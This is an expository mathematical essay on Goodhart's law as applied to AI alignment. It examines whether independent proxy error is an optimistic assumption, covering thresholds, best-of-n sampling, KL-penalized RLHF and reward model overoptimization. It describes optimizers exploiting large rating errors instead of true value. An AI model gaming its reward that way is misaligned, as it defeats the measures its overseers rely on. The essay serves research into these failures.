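# Is independent proxy error an optimistic or a pessimistic assumption about Goodhart's law?

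## The model: true value, error and selection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and the familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. A university that promotes researchers by citation count will get more citations, but not necessarily better research.

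In recent years, a handful of authors have turned Goodhart's law into theorems. They usually give one probability distribution to the true value, meaning what people want, and another to the error in the measure, then work out what happens to the true value when someone selects hard on the measure. Most of these theorems also assume that the error is statistically independent of the true value, which keeps the mathematics manageable but which hardly anyone defends as realistic. The assumption is optimistic if optimizing a flawed measure usually goes worse than the independent model predicts, in which case people who rely on the theorems trust their measures too much. If it usually goes better, the assumption is pessimistic and they trust their measures too little.

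Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, supply a convenient example. Someone generates a large number of research plans, and a human rates each one. Every plan has a true value V, which is how good it really is by the standard people care about. The human can't observe V and gives the plan a proxy score U. The proxy error X is the score minus the true value, so that

U = V + X.

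A plan worth 4 but rated 9 has an error of 5, and a positive error means the plan is overrated. The baseline is E[V], the average true value before any selection, which is what someone picking plans at random would get on average.

### What independence adds

The equation holds for any score and any true value, because X is defined as the difference between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise define their discrepancy as measure minus goal, and then suppose "for simplicity" that it is independent of the goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" by the same subtraction with the sign reversed, and this definition does not require independence either.

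Independence means that you can't infer anything about a plan's error from its true value. Raters would have to overrate brilliant plans by five points as often as they overrate worthless ones by five points. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if, for example, ratings run from 0 to 10 while a plan can do unlimited damage. A plan worth −50 then has an error of at least 50, and a plan worth 5 has an error of at most 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that when the score has no long tail but the true goal does, the upper tail of the error is roughly the mirror image of the goal's lower tail. They add that their theorems don't cover this case, because the error and the goal are then probably dependent.

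Kwa and Thomas worry that V and X spread out together, because they expect complicated plans to have larger effects on the world, for good or ill, and to be harder to rate. They allow that dependence between V and X might sometimes help, since a really good plan can be easy to check (a formal proof, for instance).

Whether the error is independent of true value also depends on the units of the score. If a rater doubles every score, the ranking of the plans and the top tenth stay the same, but the error changes from X = U − V to 2U − V = V + 2X, which rises with V if X was independent of V. A suitable rescaling can remove a linear relation between error and true value, but not the pattern Kwa and Thomas describe, where the spread of the error differs between kinds of plan.

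### Light and heavy tails

The model also depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

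The normal distribution is light-tailed. Among normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. An error with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 is heavy-tailed. Of the errors larger than 4, about 51% are larger than 5, and of the errors larger than 100, about 97% are larger than 101. Far out in a heavy tail, errors one point larger are only slightly rarer.

What a very high score is likely to consist of depends on whether V and X are heavy-tailed. If they are independent and both normal, a high total most likely includes a substantial contribution from each. If they are independent and both heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one extremely large component and one ordinary one. A scorer with finitely many possible inputs can't strictly have a heavy tail, because its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it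 gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range.

### Three ways to optimize a score

The simplest model of optimization keeps every output that scores at least a threshold t and discards the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize selection this way in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, but note that there are other kinds of pressure, such as evolution. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a threshold could describe an agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead fix the fraction of outputs to keep, say the top 1%, which determines the threshold. A smaller fraction means stronger selection. The difference between fixing t and fixing the fraction will matter below.

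Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For large n, this resembles keeping the top 1/n of outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the KL divergence to study how far this moves the distribution of outputs. The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become, averaged over outputs from the new distribution. Keeping the top thousandth makes every remaining output 1,000 times likelier, so the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, much of the literature had treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact, and it gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the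 formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close when every output is very improbable, as with long texts and moderate n.

The third model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on human judgments. Here the optimizer chooses a whole distribution of outputs, called a policy, to maximize

E[U] − β · KL(new policy, original policy).

β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original distribution. The solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 2, if one plan scores ten points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148. Lowering β means optimizing harder. Some authors cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for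 reward optimization*, set a fixed limit on KL divergence and test both best-of-n and this kind of exponential reweighting.

Kwa and Thomas warn that real training does more than condition on a high score, because the training algorithm's inductive biases also affect which high-scoring solutions it finds. All three models omit these biases.

### The pass-rate identity

Take the threshold model. A plan of true value v gets through if its error is at least t − v. Write p_t(v) for the chance of that, the pass rate:

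p_t(v) = P(X ≥ t − v, given V = v).

The fraction of all plans that pass is the average pass rate, P(U ≥ t) = E[p_t(V)]. Among the plans that pass, each true value appears in proportion to how common it was originally times its pass rate, so

E[V given U ≥ t] = E[V · p_t(V)] / E[p_t(V)].

Subtract the baseline from both sides and put the right-hand side over a common denominator. The numerator becomes E[V · p_t(V)] − E[V] · E[p_t(V)], which is the definition of a covariance. Hence

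E[V given U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, p_t(V)) / P(U ≥ t).

The derivation needs a finite average true value and a threshold that some plans pass, but it doesn't need independence. Error affects the result only through the pass rate, so two different explanations of why raters make mistakes will give the same average true value if they give the same p_t. Doubling both the scores and the threshold doesn't change any pass rate, so the units of the scores don't matter.

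Under independence, the condition "given V = v" can be dropped, so the pass rate is P(X ≥ t − v). Kwa and colleagues use the same weight, P(X > t − v), when they integrate over true values in one of their proofs.

The formula is a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Frank writes in *The Price Equation Program* (2018) that when selection acts and the trait itself doesn't change, the average trait shifts by the covariance between fitness and the trait. Here the trait is true value, and fitness is a plan's pass rate divided by the average pass rate. Gardner notes in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) that the equation compares the average of some quantity across two collections of things and has uses outside biology.

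Selection raises the average true value when better plans tend to pass more often, and lowers it when worse plans do. If every plan has the same chance of passing, those that pass are a random sample and their average stays at the baseline, no matter how few pass.

Suppose 80% of plans are ordinary and worth 0, and 20% are good and worth 10, so the baseline is 2. With a threshold of 12, a good plan needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and an ordinary plan needs at least 12. If 30% of good plans and 5% of ordinary ones pass, then 6% of all plans are good and pass, 4% are ordinary and pass, and the plans that pass have an average value of 6. The identity gives the same result. The covariance is 0.2 × 10 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.4, and dividing by the 10% that pass gives a gain of 4 over the baseline.

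Suppose instead that raters judge good plans accurately but overrate slick ordinary ones, so that 2% of good plans pass and 12% of ordinary ones do. The overall pass rate is still 10%, but only one in 25 of the plans that pass is good. Their average value is 0.4, so selection has lost most of the value that a random pick would have had. Independent error could not produce these pass rates, because ordinary plans need an error of 12 or more to pass, which can't be more common than the error of 2 or more that good plans need.

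In the first version, good plans pass six times as often as the others, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 6 to 4. As the threshold t rises, both pass rates shrink towards zero, and the share of good plans among those that pass depends only on how the ratio of the two rates changes. Under independence, this is the ratio of the chance of an error of at least t − 10 to the chance of an error of at least t, so it depends on how fast the tail of X falls over ten points.

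The other two models of optimization fit the same formula, with a different weight in place of the pass rate. If w(v) is the average weight that a method gives to outputs of true value v, the average true value changes by Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)]. For the KL penalty, the weight on an output is e^(U/β). For best-of-n, ignoring ties, it is n · F(U)^(n − 1), where F(u) is the fraction of outputs that score no higher than u. If the score is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite for every β, so the exponential solution does not apply.

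### Four outcomes in the limit

Most of the theory asks what happens as the threshold rises forever. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible answers into four:

- No Goodhart effect: among the selected outputs a higher score still goes with a higher true value, and the average true value climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between score and true value fades to zero among the selected outputs, but the average true value climbs to its maximum anyway.
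- Weak: the average true value stays below some ceiling short of the maximum, however hard anyone optimizes.
- Strong: the average true value falls to its minimum.

These formal definitions overlap. Any case that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one. When V and X are normal, the correlation is positive at every threshold but shrinks towards zero, so this case meets both of the first two definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign.

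The meanings of "weak" and "strong" have also changed. A year earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for a correlation near zero among the top scorers and "strong" for a negative one, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) keeps that usage. The same example can be strong under the older definitions and weak under the newer ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add independent error with a power-law tail. The correlation turns negative, which they call strong, while the average true value rises and then falls back to the baseline of one half. Under the newer definitions this is only weak, since one half is well above the minimum. Kwa and Thomas call this return to the baseline catastrophic Goodhart, which overstates it a little, since the result is no worse than no optimization at all.

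Overoptimization is a separate notion, which Aouad and colleagues define as a regime in which pushing the proxy higher strictly lowers the true reward. A fall in the selected average from 6 to 5 therefore counts, even if the baseline is 2.

### Optimistic or pessimistic compared with what

To determine whether independence is an optimistic or a pessimistic assumption, we hold the distributions of true values and errors fixed and vary only the dependence between them. In the independent case, errors are assigned at random, regardless of true value. Independence is optimistic if the real average true value after selection is lower than the independent case predicts, and pessimistic if it is higher. This comparison does not involve the baseline, so independence can be optimistic even when optimization does real good, as long as it does less good than the independent case predicts.

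Even so, the answer can depend on how one makes the comparison. In the same population, 80% of plans are ordinary and worth 0, and 20% are good and worth 10. Suppose raters overrate half of the good plans by 5 points, overrate one ordinary plan in a hundred by 60, and get everything else right. Overall, 10% of plans have an error of 5 and 0.8% have an error of 60. In the independent case, those same percentages apply within both the good and the ordinary plans.

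| What is selected | Average true value, independent case | Average true value, actual | Independence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 12 or more | 7.7 | 9.3 | pessimistic |
| The top 2.8% of scores | 7.7 | 7.1 | optimistic |
| Scores of 50 or more | 2.0 | 0 | optimistic |

At a threshold of 12, the actual errors do some good. The 5-point errors all occur on good plans, which need only a small boost to pass, so 10.8% of plans pass, against 2.8% in the independent case. The first row therefore compares a loose selection with a tight one. If the actual selection is also limited to 2.8%, greatly overrated ordinary plans take up more than a quarter of the places, and the actual errors do harm instead. At a threshold of 50, only the 60-point errors matter. The same 0.8% of plans pass in both cases, but in the actual case all of them are worthless, while the independent case gives the baseline.

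The right basis of comparison depends on how plans are chosen. The first row suits someone who approves any plan rated above a fixed mark, and the second suits someone with a budget for a fixed number of plans. Gao, Schulman and Hilton met a similar difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), when they optimized language models against reward models, which are networks trained to predict which output people would prefer. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, but the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

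The last two rows of the table also differ in how far the selection goes, but assuming independence errs in the same direction in both. The direction differs between the first and last rows, which both fix a threshold. A theorem about the limit applies to the last row, but people who optimize real systems stop short of the limit. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment chose among 60,000 outputs, which is a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy. Whether that is close to the limit depends on the tails of the distributions.

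## What independent error predicts

### The floor

Independence limits how badly selection can go, whatever the tails look like. If the error is independent of true value, then at every threshold that some plans pass,

E[V given U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas left the proof as an exercise. Its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, solves it by taking one size of error at a time. If the threshold is 12, plans that raters overrate by exactly 5 points pass if they are worth at least 7. Under independence, the plans overrated by 5 points have the same distribution of true values as the whole population, so removing those worth less than 7 can't bring their average below the baseline. The same argument works for every other size of error, so the average true value of all the plans that pass can't be below the baseline either.

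The pass rate leads to the same result. A better plan needs a smaller error to reach the threshold t, so its pass rate, p_t(v) = P(X ≥ t − v), never falls as v rises. If two plans drawn at random are worth V and V′, the covariance between true value and pass rate is half the average of (V − V′)(p_t(V) − p_t(V′)). This product is never negative because the better plan never has the lower pass rate. Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty also give more weight to higher scores, so the floor holds for them too.

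Besides putting a floor under the average, independent error keeps selection from making harmful plans more common. Plans worth less than some amount, say −50, pass no more often than plans worth more, so their share among the plans that pass can't exceed their share in the original population. If one plan in a thousand does serious damage, then at most one in a thousand of the selected plans does, however hard anyone selects and however biased the raters are. Much of the worry about Goodhart's law is that optimization will select for harmful outputs that happen to score well, and independence rules that out without a theorem about tails.

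### The dispute over "catastrophic"

A reader of these results objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart" because a return to the baseline does no damage. The reader added that someone at an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless and continue without slowing down.

Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where training a network on a new task reduces its performance on an old one to about chance, but not much lower. He also argued that the baseline can be a bad outcome. If training on human feedback returns a language model's true value to the baseline, the model is no better aligned than it was before. For a superintelligent system, the baseline might mean putting the world into a random state, which would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense.

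Both points can be true, because the theorem only compares the result with the baseline and doesn't show how good the baseline is. The reassuring reading also depends on the error being independent. Kwa said that the team hadn't studied outcomes below the baseline because their assumptions make such outcomes impossible, and that he thought the failures they had left out were more important overall.

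### Heavy-tailed error: back to the baseline

Whether selection stays above the floor depends on how steeply the pass rate rises with true value. In the earlier population, 80% of plans are worth 0 and 20% are worth 10. For that population, the table gives the average true value of the plans that pass under three kinds of independent error.

| Threshold | Power-law error, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | Exponential error, mean 5 | Normal error, standard deviation 5 |
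|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

With power-law error, a threshold of 12 works very well, because a good plan needs an error of at least 2 to pass, while an ordinary one needs at least 12, which is 216 times rarer. At a threshold of 1,000, the good plan needs at least 990 and the ordinary one at least 1,000. Errors that large are almost equally common, so the good plan's 10 points of real merit make it only 3% more likely to pass.

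Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes that first column. It has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V given U ≥ t] tends to E[V]. The third condition is slightly stronger than requiring a heavy tail. It means that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Power laws and log-normal distributions satisfy it, as do tails that fall like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that V has a density, though the authors suspect this assumption is unnecessary.

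The proof compares each plan's pass rate with that of a plan worth 0. It picks a distance h that grows with t, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h) and P(X > t) become nearly equal. For the 1/x³ error, the square root of t will do. At t = 10,000 this gives h = 100, and over true values from −100 to 100 the pass rate stays within about 3% of its value at 0. The proof then splits the plans into four groups by true value:

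- Below −h. Such plans become rare as h grows, and they pass less often than a plan worth 0. Because V has a finite mean, their effect on the average fades away.
- Between −h and h. Almost all plans end up here. The pass rate is nearly flat, so the plans that pass have nearly the same mix of true values as before.
- Between h and t − h. These plans need a moderately large true value and a moderately large error at once. With the 1/x³ tail, one error above 100 has a probability of one in a million, while two errors above 50 have a probability of about one in 16 billion. A single enormous error is a much likelier way to reach the threshold.
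- Above t − h. These plans are good enough to pass almost unaided. They would raise the average a lot, but the fourth condition makes them too rare compared with huge errors.

Only the group between −h and h matters in the limit, and its average is the baseline.

The result fails without something like the factor t^p in the fourth condition. Suppose P(V > v) = 1/v^3.5 and P(X > x) = 1/x³ for values above 1. The error has the heavier tail, so high scores come mostly from error. At a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of the plans that pass are worth 10,000 or more. But these plans are worth 14,000 on average, so they add about 140 points to the average across all passing plans. This contribution grows like the square root of t, so the average true value rises without limit as t grows. For power laws, Theorem 5 applies only if the exponents differ by more than 1. Kwa and Thomas point out that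 if V instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, the two swap roles in the theorem, and the average error returns to its baseline.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated the effect with best-of-n sampling. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and, in most runs, gave X a standard deviation of 1, so that most of the variation in scores came from V. They took the best of up to 65,536 draws, with 100 trials for each setting. With normal error, V rose steadily as n increased. In five of six combinations of a normal or mildly heavy-tailed V with log-normal or Student-t error, V peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, V peaked only near the top of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above zero.

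These simulations fit the theorem, but they also show that a result about the limit can miss what happens under weaker selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed one case with power-law tails where the error had a much heavier tail than V but only 1/256 of its standard deviation. The harmful effect appeared when selection reached about one in four million, so people selecting less strictly would see their measure working well.

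### Light-tailed error: true value without limit

The normal error in the table has the opposite effect. The higher the threshold, the more a 10-point advantage matters, because each additional point of error becomes harder to come by than the one before. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues states this for an error independent of V whose tail satisfies

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V given U > t] tends to infinity. The theorem holds whether the upper tail of V is heavy or light.

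The proof fixes a level c and compares the plans worth less than c with those worth more than c + 1. A plan in the lower group passes with probability at most P(X > t − c), and a plan in the upper group with probability at least P(X > t − c − 1). The ratio of the first bound to the second tends to zero as t rises, so among the plans that pass, the upper group eventually outnumbers the lower by any factor, however rare it was at first. Terrible plans in the lower group can't cancel this gain, because the floor also applies within that group and keeps its average from falling below what it was before selection. The overall average therefore eventually exceeds c, and since c can be as high as one likes, the average grows without limit.

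For independent normal variables with mean zero, an explicit formula is available:

E[V given U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V and X have the same variance, each additional point of score raises the expected value of V by half a point, whether the score is 2 or 200.

The exponential distribution falls between the cases in Theorems 5 and 6. Each additional point of error lowers the probability by the same factor, so the pass rate rises with true value at a rate that doesn't depend on the threshold. In the table, good plans pass e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as ordinary ones at every threshold, and the average stays at 6.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a similar result for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the exponential error has a mean of 0.1, the selected average levels off at about 0.90, after which further optimization neither helps nor harms.

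Even outside the exponential case, a light tail isn't quite enough for Theorem 6. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* warns that when the error has a very "jumpy" tail, the average true value may not approach any limit. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors come only in sizes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with probability proportional to e^(−size). At a threshold of 1,130, a plan that passes most likely has an error of 1,000 and a true value just over 130. At 1,150, a plan with that error would need a true value of at least 150, which is so improbable that an error of 10,000 becomes more likely. A plan with an error of 10,000 passes regardless of its true value, so the average falls back to near zero. It stays there until the threshold approaches 10,000, when the pattern repeats with a higher peak.

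### What happens to the correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly study a different quantity, the correlation between score and true value among the selected plans. With normal variables, this correlation weakens as selection gets stricter, because scores that pass a high threshold cluster just above it and leave little variation to correlate with true value. But it weakens slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the true value's, the correlation stays clearly positive under their approximation until selection is stricter than about one in 270,000.

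Power-law error can make the correlation negative. Under the 1/x³ tail, errors that exceed some large value x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 100, a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, so the worthless plans that pass score 150 on average. A plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 99, and such plans score 149.5 on average when they pass. Among plans that pass, a higher score is thus slight evidence of a worse plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors of this kind, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation before selection. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, but keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

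Their result for two power laws needs a correction. Write a for the exponent of the tail of V and b for that of X, so that the larger exponent belongs to the lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a correlation tending to 1 when V has the heavier tail, and a negative correlation whenever X does. For a − b between 0 and 2, the negative sign rests on a constant that they state to be positive and that is proportional to

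ab / ((a − 1)(b − 1)) − a / (a − 2).

With a = 3.5 and b = 3, this is 2.1 − 2.33, which is negative. In general, it is positive only if a − b is greater than 1, so when the error's tail is only slightly heavier, the correlation stays positive as it weakens. This agrees with the example above, where the average true value kept rising with the same exponents, and the boundary matches the one in Theorem 5.

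Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the independent case in a grid. Light-tailed error gives no Goodhart effect if V is heavy-tailed and a benign one if V is light-tailed. Heavy-tailed error gives a weak Goodhart effect if V is light-tailed, and if both are heavy-tailed the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The grid is a fair first guide, but exponential error doesn't fit it. An exponential tail is light, but the average true value in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example stays at 0.90 when the maximum is 1, which is a weak Goodhart effect by Majka and El-Mhamdi's own definition.

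### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty the independent case becomes simpler, and the error's tail matters much less. The optimal policy's weight on each output, e^(U/β), splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, outputs of every true value get the same average factor from their errors, E[e^(X/β)]. That factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A true value v that had probability density f(v) ends up with

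f(v) · e^(v/β) / E[e^(V/β)].

An optimizer using the true value as its score, with the same β, would produce exactly this distribution, so the error has no effect on it.

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues states that E[V] under this optimal policy tends to infinity as β falls to zero, provided that X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. The theorem also needs X and V to be independent, a requirement that appears in the paper's discussion section but not in the formal statement. For example, if V is normal and X = −2V, every condition in the formal statement holds, but the score is −V and optimization drives true value to minus infinity.

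Two other details need repair. An exponential error with mean 5 is light-tailed, but E[e^(X/β)] is infinite for every β of 5 or less, so no optimal policy exists for those β. The tails must be lighter than every exponential if β is to fall to zero. The last step of the printed proof also treats E[V] as already infinite, which is what the proof was meant to establish. The factorization supplies the missing step, because multiplying the density of V by e^(v/β) shifts probability towards higher values, and as β falls to zero the average of V approaches its upper limit, which is infinite here.

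To see what would have to happen for true value to fall, write λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means harder optimization. The average true value is E[V e^(λU)] / E[e^(λU)], with both expectations over the original outputs. Differentiating this ratio gives E[VU] − E[V] · E[U], now under the optimized policy, and that is the covariance of V and U. Since U = V + X,

dE[V]/dλ = Var(V) + Cov(X, V).

If V and X start out independent, their covariance is zero at every λ, because the reweighting factor is a product of a term in V and a term in X, which keeps them independent. True value therefore never falls, whatever the distribution of the error. It falls only if the covariance is below −Var(V), which means that error drops by more than one point, on average, for each additional point of true value. This is the covariance under the optimized policy, which can differ a lot from the covariance among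 the original outputs.

Independent error still limits how much optimization can raise the true value V, because shifting the error X uses up KL divergence. When V and X are independent, the total divergence is the sum of the divergence from shifting each one. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is 1,000 on one output in a billion and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 15 nats and no error, the optimizer could raise the average true value to about 5.5. With the error, the policy that maximizes the score gives three quarters of its probability to outputs overrated by 1,000 points, and the average true value rises by only 0.02. Kwa and colleagues expect something similar when developers cap the divergence and errors can be very large. They argue that once the score is high, making the errors more severe raises it more effectively than preserving quality does.

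The average true value does eventually rise, reaching 1 at β = 1 as it would without error, but the divergence is then about 21.2 nats instead of 0.5. Theorems 1 to 3 of Kwa and colleagues cover strictly heavy-tailed scores, where this solution doesn't apply, and don't assume independence.

### A test for independence

Theorems 5 and 6 describe the limit, but people who optimize real systems need to know whether a little more selection will help or hurt. When the error is independent, the answer depends on whether its density is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. Each additional point of error then multiplies the density by the same factor as the previous point or a smaller one. Normal, uniform and exponential errors are log-concave, but heavy-tailed errors are not.

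If independent error has a log-concave density f, the expected true value never falls as the score rises, for any distribution of V. To see this, compare plans worth v with better plans worth v + d, all with the same score u. The better plans have errors smaller by d, so the evidence of the score multiplies the odds in their favour by

f(u − v − d) / f(u − v).

Log-concavity means that this ratio never falls as u rises. So for any two values of V, a higher score never makes the higher value less likely relative to the lower one, and E[V given U = u] can't fall as u rises. The average V of the selected plans can't fall either when the threshold or n increases, because both changes move the selected scores upwards.

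The result holds for every V only if f is log-concave. If it isn't, then for some d the ratio falls over some range of scores. In a population with just two kinds of plan, d points apart, the expected true value then falls as the score rises through that range. For thresholds alone, a slightly weaker condition is enough: the tail probability P(X ≥ x) must be log-concave.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed the average true value for a V spread evenly between 0 and 1 with log-normal error. As the threshold increased, the average rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before, though they warned that the numerical computations might be unreliable. By Theorem 5, the average must eventually return to one half. The log-normal tail also shrinks at a rate that climbs to a single peak and then declines, so the average must rise until the threshold reaches that peak and fall once the threshold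 is more than 1 beyond it. A second rise would have to fit into the narrow gap between, so it is probably a numerical artefact.

A light tail doesn't guarantee log-concavity. Suppose raters' errors are usually normal with standard deviation 1, but one plan in a hundred, good or bad, happens to appeal to them and gets 30 extra points. The tail is still as light as a normal one. In the population where 20% of plans are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the plans that pass a threshold of 5 have an average true value of 9.6. At a threshold of 25, only plans with the extra points pass, and their average is the population average of 2. At 35, only good plans with the extra points pass, so the average is 10. Someone who raised the threshold from 5 to 25 would see severe overoptimization, even though the error is independent and light-tailed and Theorem 6 is true.

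Kwa and colleagues write that independent, light-tailed error prevents overoptimization, and they suggest that when reward models with apparently light tails overoptimize anyway, the explanation is that error depends on true value. This inference is sound for the exact optimum under a KL penalty, where it doesn't require light tails as long as the optimum exists. For thresholds and best-of-n, it requires a log-concave error distribution. If true value falls as selection gets stricter, either the error depends on true value or its distribution has a bump or a heavy tail somewhere in the range.

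## Error that rises with true value

The floor doesn't require error to be independent of true value. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors expected similar results to hold under a much weaker assumption. A reader replied that any replacement would need a realistic justification. One such justification is that raters overrate good plans more than bad ones. Spending longer on a plan may improve it and also make it look even better than it is.

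### Positive association

The right way to say that error rises with true value comes from engineering. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967), in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, were interested in how reliable a system is when its components don't fail independently. They compared three ways in which two variables can go together, which for error and true value are, from weakest to strongest:

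- Cov(X, V) ≥ 0.
- Cov(f(X), g(V)) ≥ 0 for all non-decreasing functions f and g.
- Cov(f(X, V), g(X, V)) ≥ 0 for all functions f and g that never fall when X or V rises.

Positive association is the strongest of these. It extends the floor in two lines. Let I be 1 if a plan passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Neither V nor I ever falls when X or V rises, so

Cov(V, I) ≥ 0, and therefore

E[V given U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, I) / P(U ≥ t) ≥ 0.

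The equation is the pass-rate identity again, since p_t(v) is the average of I over plans worth v. As with independent error, the floor doesn't depend on the tails, and it also holds for best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty. Selection still can't make plans worth less than −50 more common, because the indicator that a plan is worth at least −50 is also a non-decreasing function of V.

Independent variables are positively associated, so the floor from the previous section is a special case. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, prove the association by writing the covariance of f and g as a sum of two parts. For the first part, V is fixed, and f and g both rise with X, so their covariance is non-negative. For the second, the averages of f and g over X both rise with V, so the covariance of those averages is non-negative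 too. At the opposite extreme from independence, the error is a non-decreasing function of true value, and the score ranks every plan correctly even if the error is heavy-tailed.

The same report proves that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are themselves associated, which covers the effort example. Suppose a plan's true value is the effort spent on it plus luck, and its error is half the effort plus the rater's mood. If effort, luck and mood are independent, they are associated, so true value and error are too. The same holds for any shared cause that pushes both upwards, whatever the exact formulas, provided that all other influences on them are independent and each has a consistent direction.

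A positive covariance between X and V isn't enough. In the earlier example with errors of 5 and 60 points, the average error was 2.5 for good plans and 0.6 for ordinary plans, so the covariance was positive. Yet every plan that scored 50 or more was worthless, because only ordinary plans had 60-point errors.

### Weaker conditions for the floor

Full association is more than the floor needs. It is enough that large errors are at least as common among the better plans as in the whole population, wherever one draws the line between better and worse:

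P(X ≥ x, given V ≥ v) ≥ P(X ≥ x) for every x and v.

Statisticians call this positive quadrant dependence, and it follows from the middle condition in the list above. Positive quadrant dependence is sufficient because, for any true value v, a plan worth v or more is certain to pass if its error is at least t − v, while a plan worth less than v can pass only if its error is more than t − v. Errors that large are at least as common among plans worth v or more, so those plans pass at least as often. Since this is true for every v, selection can't lower the average true value.

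The earlier argument from the pass rate also holds without independence, as long as p_t(v) never falls as v rises. Error can therefore fall as true value rises, but not so fast that a better plan becomes less likely to pass.

A rising pass rate and positive association are different conditions, and neither implies the other. *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence* (Esary and Proschan, 1967) gives an example of positive association without a rising pass rate. Adapted to plans, the example has four equally common kinds, to which we can assign true values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Raters overrate 40%, 60%, 50% and 70% of them respectively, always by 10 points. Error and true value are positively associated, but at a threshold of 10 only the overrated plans pass, so the pass rate falls from 60% for plans worth 1 to 50% for plans worth 2. The plans that pass have an average value of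 about 1.68, against a baseline of 1.5.

Their main theorem also shows that X and V are associated whenever P(X > x, given V > v) never falls as v rises. In the example, the share of overrated plans is 55% overall, 60% among plans worth at least 1, 60% among those worth at least 2, and 70% among those worth 3. Someone with a sample of carefully checked plans could estimate these shares, although the sample would contain few of the very large errors that matter most under strong selection.

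### Above the baseline but below independence

None of these conditions is enough to make positively associated error better than independent error. Positively associated error can be worse than independent error when the population has three kinds of plan. With only two kinds, it can't be worse at any fixed threshold, because the association can only raise the pass rate of the good plans and lower that of the ordinary ones.

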